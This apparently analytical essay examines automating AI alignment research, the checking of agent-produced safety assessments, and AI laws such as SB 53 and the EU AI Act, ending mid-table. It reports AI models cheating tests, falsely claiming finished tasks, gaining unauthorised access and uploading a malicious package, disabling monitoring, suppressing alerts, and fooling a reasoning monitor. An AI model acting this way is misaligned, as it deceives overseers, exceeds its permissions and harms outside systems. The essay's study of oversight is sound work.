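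Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposal gives too much power to the state. He complained that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut others out, because they can afford lawyers. Tech Trenches shares this concern about established companies and compares Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market, with a challenger that would face the same costs with far less money.

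The waiting period is a weak example of this. If the law copied Anthropic's rule, it would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so a company still catching up could use its newest model immediately. The legal and testing costs in the rest of Amodei's plan are a more plausible barrier.

Freedom Bunker objects that the law would bind only American companies, while Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. It also notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large part of any lead. But a 90-day wait would delay research by less than 90 days, because research continues with the previous model. The loss would approach 90 days only if the new model did nearly all the research far faster than its predecessor, which is the situation the rule is meant to prevent. A law would also slow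 every American company at the frontier.

The objection about China is stronger in that situation, when waiting would set developers back the most. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. In the essay, Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait set developers back 45 days, each generation of models would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, so several generations could exhaust it unless China slowed down too.

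### Teams of agents

Researchers increasingly direct several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at the same time during busy periods, and over a tenth ran 16 or more. Some of these agents work on unrelated tasks. Others are subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its own task, so the researcher may never have instructed them.

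*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, compared teams of AI agents working towards a common goal with individual agents. The teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions.

Division of labour might explain this. If one agent writes a plan, another carries it out and another reports the result, none of them has to consider the whole task. A target such as "raise the score" is easy to pass on, while the reservations that came with it may get lost. Human organisations have the same problem, but their members also talk outside their assigned roles.

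The finding makes it harder to approve models for research. A company that tests a model in single sessions learns only how one copy behaves, so it would have to test teams separately. The finding also creates an awkward incentive to use teams, because a manager who compares a team with a single agent by results alone will choose the team.

The forum that agents shared in Anthropic's August runs helped them build on one another's ideas, but it could also have spread ways to cheat. Alignment research is as exposed to this risk as any other work. Researchers could measure the forum's effect on cheating by repeating the sycophancy run with five agents that share a forum and five that work separately, giving both groups the same number of hours, and comparing how often the monitor rejects their code. At roughly $1,200 a run, they could afford to do this several times.

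### How many people are left to object

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the core challenge of automating AI research is to ensure that the process "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process" (quoted in Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*). A company in which five people commanded all the agents would meet that goal. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that a few people in command of a large automated workforce would face fewer human checks on their actions. Apollo Research raised the same concern that year in a report on internal deployment.

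A leader who wants to do something harmful normally needs help from other people, who can refuse, resign or tell someone outside. A leader who expects this may not try. Suppose a project needs 200 employees, and each has a 2 percent chance of objecting seriously. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and the project needs only five employees, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

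Employees influence one another, so 200 people provide fewer than 200 independent judgements. AI agents provide even fewer, because thousands of copies of one model, given similar instructions, will probably all comply or all refuse.

Much of what the public knows about AI companies comes from employees who objected, such as Leike and the members of the Superalignment team who spoke to Kahn. If that team had been two managers and 10,000 AI agents, far fewer people could have spoken out.

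The need to recruit staff is another check that automation could weaken. To spread responsible practices, Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works because companies compete for scarce researchers. A company that needed few of them would have less reason to care why they went elsewhere.

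Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a scenario in which people still control the direction and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes it is on this path and warns of risks such as authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns tailored to individuals.

One remedy is for a company to divide authority by requiring two people from different departments to approve any large run or any instruction that loosens an agent's restrictions. This is inexpensive and would also catch honest mistakes, but it gives little protection if the same executive can dismiss both people.

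Developers could also train models to refuse seriously harmful or illegal orders, even from the company's leadership. This would restore some of the resistance that employees used to provide, unless the leadership trained it away. But it conflicts with another aim of alignment research, because a model that overrides instructions it judges wrong is harder to control, and its judgement may be mistaken.

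Records of the instructions given to AI agents may be a more promising check. A company can automatically store every instruction it gives an agent, whereas two executives can agree on something in a corridor without leaving a record. For the check to work, someone who doesn't report to the people giving the instructions would have to read a sample of the records. Embedded evaluators could do this if their agreements covered it, although the company's leadership would still control the system that keeps the records.

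A more ambitious remedy is to give several organisations access to models of similar strength, so that no small group has a workforce that nobody else can match. But wider access creates more opportunities for theft and misuse.

The best reply to this argument is that research companies still depend heavily on people. METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted researchers, and OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks without human help. OpenAI's documented human effort on safety and alignment also rose 77 percent between January and September, through new hires and transfers. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security and plans to add more than 100.

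Researchers' preferences suggest that this dependence could weaken. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. The choice was hypothetical, and three months is a short time to be without colleagues. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

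## Who checks the results

Alignment research is easiest to check when it makes a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. If an AI agent reports that a training method makes a model more honest, another group can test the method on a different model. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, which has no such test. Deciding whether fifty experiments together show that a model is safe to release is conceptual in this sense, even if each experiment is sound.

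Carlsmith thinks safe automation has to meet several conditions. People need a way to evaluate the research, including the part that no experiment can test. Either the agents must not be scheming (covertly seeking power and undermining the research to get it), or people must find a way to get good work safely from agents that are scheming. Companies also have to provide enough time, data, compute and staff. He thinks any of these conditions could plausibly fail.

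He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve how everything else is checked. For example, agents could run many experiments on whether human judges reach better verdicts after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question.

Carlsmith also distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. A reader checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review, and most people do some of both. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a deliberately hidden bug. Such a review is usually good enough because there are reasons to trust the colleague. Those reasons are weaker for an AI agent, so the same review gives less assurance.

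### How a safety assessment can go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Agents and people study the new model and combine their evidence into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the first agents are not scheming and nobody sabotages anything.

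Alignment researchers have to test stand-ins, so someone must judge what the results imply about real use. Human judgement on such questions is both uncertain and systematically flawed, so reviewers will approve some wrong answers.

Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that reviewers approve. Reviewers catch the errors they can see, so the remaining errors are increasingly the ones that people tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. A reviewer might check the statistics carefully and still overlook the file name.

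People or agents then have to combine the studies into an overall assessment. Even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct, the assessment will be overconfident if the studies share a hidden weakness and whoever combines them treats them as independent. The company deploys the model based on that assessment, and the error may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents because copies of one model have the same training and produce far more work for people to review. Current models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default when Anthropic gave it coding tasks that were impossible to complete. In 29 percent of samples in a similar OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task. Bowkis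 and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### How a hundred studies can count as five

One example is a set of ten papers that all find a new model safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much sharing a theory matters.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each describe a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

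Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model then has about a 10 percent chance of passing all ten, and there is about a 9 percent chance that this model, which passed them all, is scheming. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, but research that reduced the chance of the theory being wrong to 2 percent would lower it to about 2 percent.

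A standard formula from survey statistics gives a more general sense of the loss. If *n* studies estimate the same quantity equally precisely, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, then

effective number of studies = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the truth. Averaging *n* studies with independent errors divides the variance by *n*. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, because the errors' shared part doesn't cancel out. For 100 studies with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent studies is 100 / 20.8, or about five.

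| Average correlation | 10 studies | 100 studies | 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the agents' studies have a correlation of *r* with one another, they can never count as more than 1 / *r* independent studies, however many the agents produce. Adding an independent group helps much more than adding studies from the same group. If two groups each produce 50 studies, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between them, the 100 studies count as about nine independent ones, while a thousand studies from one group count as about five.

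A safety assessment is more complicated than an average, and nobody knows the right value of *r*, which may also change. A reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues compared the problem to the credit models that banks used before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from years in which house prices only rose, so the models worked until prices fell. Similarly, errors that look unrelated in studies of today's models could appear together in a model that has learned to manipulate its own training.

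### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on a related task with a clear answer and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if people can't tell a good design from a bad one, they can't directly check whether the skill carried over.

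The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. Two agents might debate whether a paper is sound until they reach a single disputed step that a person can check. Debate helps less when that step is a matter of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers to the parts of a question when each answer is a probability and the errors are correlated.

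Some of the suggested research would be useful even if neither remedy works. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that let another agent predict the conclusions of the original work. People would then have much less to check. A team could also have an agent plant errors in a set of papers, then count how many the reviewers find. A company that did this regularly could at least report how many planted errors its reviewers catch, though agents' accidental errors may look different.

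### Can researchers learn from their mistakes?

The weakest premise in the argument is that alignment researchers can't correct their errors through repeated trial, as other scientists do. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, and later experiments and theory persuaded physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is different because a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the researchers' error.

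So far, companies have been able to learn from some serious errors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

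Anthropic made a similar admission in September 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents, all during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

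Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added such tests. In one simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

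These cases show that iteration can work with current models, but it was slow. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after it had released several newer models. Its first search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, had missed the ones from this incident.

Anthropic also got its first explanation wrong. In July it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Later experiments with Mythos 5 suggested otherwise. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

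The premise is therefore too strong for models that fail visibly and do limited damage, but more plausible for a model that can hide its failures or do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Nobody knows how much warning developers would get before building such a model, so they can't assume that learning from incidents will keep working.

### When experts graded the agents' papers

Little of the evidence on automated research comes from open-ended questions that have no built-in score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent could not look up the answers, which were not online. For each paper, one of its original authors, who had worked on the question for months, graded the agent's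 answer.

One question, which is close to alignment, concerns the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other is how to detect when new data in a table differ too much from the data a model has previously processed.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for API calls and separate credits for chips. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did the engineering themselves, except for one bug in the agent software that people had to fix. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

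The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Neither agent spent half of its API budget.

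The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later named. But they listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. When one lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The experiment can't show how accurate the stricter reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

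Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents' papers were obviously weak, but checking them still took days of work from people who already knew the question, so the team studied only two. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a later stage, when an agent writes a paper good enough for experts to accept but wrong in a way they don't notice.

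In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two researchers said the bottleneck in coming up with new ideas is validating them. They thought AI systems could easily generate many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

### What happens to review as output grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to show how reviewers coped when AI increased the amount of work. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

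The company had nearly reached its goal after ten months. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

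People did not review less overall. There were now 310 pull requests for every 100 before, so the number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is evidence that automated review can replace some human review of ordinary code. But counting reversals misses many defects, especially those that take a long time to appear. A flawed conclusion about a model's honesty could go unnoticed for much longer than a fault in a program, which may eventually crash something or annoy a customer.

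AI developers seem to be under similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Under one proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. The team would need to understand the design, the process and the code's behavior thoroughly, and to know the findings well. It would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, which may be more than anyone in the field can do. If the team failed, it would have to stop work that depended on the research until it had fixed the problem.

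An audit like this would discourage people from approving work they haven't read. It would be less effective against the errors that most worry Bowkis and colleagues, because a team can fully understand an experiment and still be wrong about what it implies.

### Whether the institutions would be ready

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural barriers and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that AI capability limits the productivity of alignment research, and that this productivity will therefore grow along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most of the work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months. Some plans also rely on it, leaving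 most alignment research until AI agents are capable enough to do it quickly.

There are many recent examples of such barriers. OpenAI's Superalignment team had prominent leaders and a public promise of compute, but its members said it couldn't get the chips. The Alignment Project took almost seven months to go from opening applications to announcing grants, which is longer than a six-month critical period. OpenAI took two months to turn Altman's promise to outside evaluators into signed agreements, and a similar delay would use up a third of that period.

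If the paper is right, companies and funders that postpone the research still can't postpone preparing for it. Before the period began, they would need trained reviewers, access agreements, secure computers, reserved compute, and someone with clear authority to delay a deployment. They could test these arrangements by having today's agents produce a safety assessment and timing how long people take to check it.

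The best reply is that intelligence clearly is a bottleneck today. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had money, chips and time left over, and failed because of poor judgement. A small team inside an existing fellowship programme got useful results from agents on problems that researchers already know how to measure, without any new institution. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that this may not extend to open-ended research. Institutions can also move faster when they want to. Coefficient Giving, for example, confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution in six weeks.

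There is reason to start preparing early for checks on safety research done with AI systems. A new model could remove much of the capability bottleneck on the day a company begins using it, while hiring reviewers and negotiating access would still take months. More capable agents could help with some of this work, such as drafting benchmarks, but they couldn't grant an outside reviewer access to the company or make its leadership accept an unwelcome finding.

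### Choosing a checker

A company can ask several kinds of checker to look at an agent's results, and each is likely to miss different things.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team that ran the agents | Knows the experiment and has all the data | Shares the agents' starting assumptions and wants the result to hold |
| Another team in the company | Has less attachment to the result | Often uses the same models, methods and tests, and has the same employer |
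| Other AI models | Can read everything quickly | May share the agents' errors or believe their explanations |
| Outside reviewers | Most likely to question the company's assumptions | Few people, slow, and dependent on the access they get |

The team that ran an experiment is best placed to catch ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic's researchers caught several of the reward hacks in the April experiment. But a team that has already accepted a theory tends to interpret each new result in terms of that theory. Another team can help by repeating the central experiment with its own code and data, rather than only reading the first team's report, which includes only what the first team thought worth including.

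Only AI reviewers can keep up with the volume. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. But in a test, the company's new monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was a simulation. Even a reviewer model from another developer may make some of the same errors as the agent, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Showing the reviewer only the agent's actions, not its explanation, might help.

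Outside reviewers are the most independent but not always consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An ordinary conference review is therefore weak evidence that a safety result is correct. A reviewer with weeks to work and access to the data can check a result much better, within the limits the company sets on that access.

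Because outside experts have so little time, companies should have them test the assumptions that many studies share. In the example of the ten papers, an expert could reduce the uncertainty far more by testing the common theory than by reading all ten carefully. The company could leave routine checks of code and statistics to AI reviewers, have people repeat a random sample of those checks to see how often the AI reviewers are wrong, and ask a separate group to look for assumptions that would overturn the whole assessment if they were false.

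### Safety cases before large training runs

A company sets out its safety assessment in a safety case so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. The company breaks its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see what would follow if a piece of evidence were wrong.

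In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before large training runs. A safety case at release comes too late for some risks, because models can do harm during training and testing. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises of the kind Anthropic runs before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment.

Before a training run starts, there is no finished model to test, so the evidence has to come from smaller models, earlier checkpoints and the safeguards around the run. OpenAI did something similar in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

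A safety case for a large run might include these claims:

- The computers used for training and testing cannot reach the open internet.
- Monitors would detect an attempt to get around this.
- The training does not reward cheating or deception.
- Staff will stop the run if a checkpoint behaves worse than an agreed limit.

An engineer can test the claim about internet access by trying to connect. Anthropic's partner had told Claude that its exercises were offline, and a reviewer who asked for evidence could have found the configuration error before any model did. The claim about rewards is much harder to establish, because researchers can look for cheating in smaller runs but still have to judge whether a larger model will find new ways to cheat.

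Writing the case down can make correlated evidence easier to see, though it doesn't remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues mention a method from safety-case research that maps the dependencies between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities. If three of the four claims rested on the same monitoring model, the map would show it. The method can't include a dependency that nobody has noticed, so the company should also pay a second group to write the strongest case against the run.

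A company that has already reserved the chips will be reluctant to reject its own case for a training run. Its reviewers therefore need to see the case early enough to change the plan, and someone outside the training team should be able to refuse approval. The case would also record what the company expected before it knew the outcome. If the company had predicted that cheating would become rarer and the first checkpoint showed more of it, the company would have good reason to doubt its other predictions while most of the run's compute was still unused.

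## What laws and voluntary agreements require

California's SB 53, one of the first American laws on frontier AI, doesn't require a company to make a safety case before a training run. It requires the company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow that plan. How much such a law does for automated safety research depends on whether it:

- covers models that a company uses only internally
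- gives any outsider access
- makes companies disclose how much research they automate or how much compute safety gets
- can be enforced

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The small training run in the earlier example used about 400 million times fewer operations, so the law doesn't affect university groups that train small models. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

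According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

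The public won't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A company has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and giving it to an evaluator doesn't count. The company could therefore use a model for research for months without publishing anything specific about it.

SB 53 gives outsiders no right of access. A company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and state in its release report how far they were involved, but it can report that they were hardly involved. The law also doesn't require companies to report figures on automated research or safety compute. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing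 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Faster AI research isn't on that list, so research agents matter under the law only if they could cause one of these outcomes.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and probably far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the fourth category.

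Only the state attorney general can sue under these rules, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the state could fine it for missing a checkable compute target that the framework included. No company has to include such a target, though, and one that later weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

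Companies can also put their stricter promises outside the compliance framework that the law requires. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking the policy therefore doesn't automatically violate SB 53, although the law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

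SB 53's rule on redactions is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports that evaluators publish under private contracts.

### Other state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows much of California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

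Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which could give outsiders a regular view of internal research. But an auditor who sees only policies and completed forms would learn much less than one who can read agents' logs.

Two California bills concern who audits AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Neither bill would make public how a company divides its compute, but a register of auditors would make it easier to see who audits which company.

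### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test and secure these models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

The Act applies less clearly to models that never leave the company. Article 2 excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased research agent, and the Commission could argue that it does.

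The EU AI Act gives outsiders the strongest access of the laws in this section. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. Developers must document the compute used to train a model, but not how they divide compute between safety and capabilities research.

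The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The threat of losing that market gives a company strong reason to comply when it sells a product there, but little reason when it uses an agent only in its American offices.

### The White House Accord

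The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest stated scope but no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They will monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and make sure that models don't hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

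The Accord covers training, so it applies to models before release. Its third layer also includes a commitment to outside assessment, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own assessor and agree on the scope. The reports go to the board, and the published terms do not require companies to release them or to disclose anything about research automation or safety compute.

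OpenAI has cited the Accord in support of its November evaluator agreements, so the Accord has had some influence. But it provides no penalty for a company that stops cooperating with its auditor. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

### Employees who report concerns

If someone switches off a monitor for a week or relabels a capabilities project as safety work, their colleagues may be the only people who know. SB 53 protects some colleagues who report it.

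The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

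SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover an engineer who builds training systems. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 doesn't require companies to give safety research any compute, so an employee who reports that a safety team can't get chips may not be reporting a violation. They would be if the company had committed to providing that compute in its safety framework.

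SB 53's list of people to whom employees may disclose information also omits journalists and outside evaluators. Whatever the facts behind OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, the law doesn't protect an employee who tells METR something the company wants to keep private. Adding embedded evaluators to the list would close this gap, and a company could still require those evaluators to keep what they learn confidential.

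An employee who qualifies for whistleblower protection and sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can stop a punishment while the case continues, and they must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from reporting.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates. Directors and senior officers see the reports at least quarterly, except any who are accused in them. Staying anonymous is harder on a small team, which is another reason to worry if agents replace most of the staff.

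European law protects more people. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, former workers and, in some circumstances, people who go public. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so a researcher in San Francisco would probably gain little from it.

### What California says happened inside OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them with too little oversight, in an environment he calls "flawed and exploitable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

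*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious these incidents were depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems.

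Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

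Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. A company that receives a subpoena can't choose its investigator or limit the questions by contract, as it can with an evaluator. The figure of 80 might never have become public under SB 53 alone, because many losses of control would cause no injury and involve no deception. California's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2027, and the state must combine the data and remove companies' names.

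### The Frontier Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July 2026. It would create a federal system of duties that increase with a company's size. Like SB 53, it defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (bill text, Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

Large developers would have to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of internal use, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and undergo an annual compliance audit. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Licensing would set a minimum standard for verifiers, but companies could still look for a lenient one.

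The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 includes no comparable power.

The table compares the bill with the law and agreements now in place. The last column gives the maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that breaks one rule for 90 days.

| Instrument | Internal models | Outside access | Automated research and safety compute | Maximum fine |
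|---|---|---|---|---|
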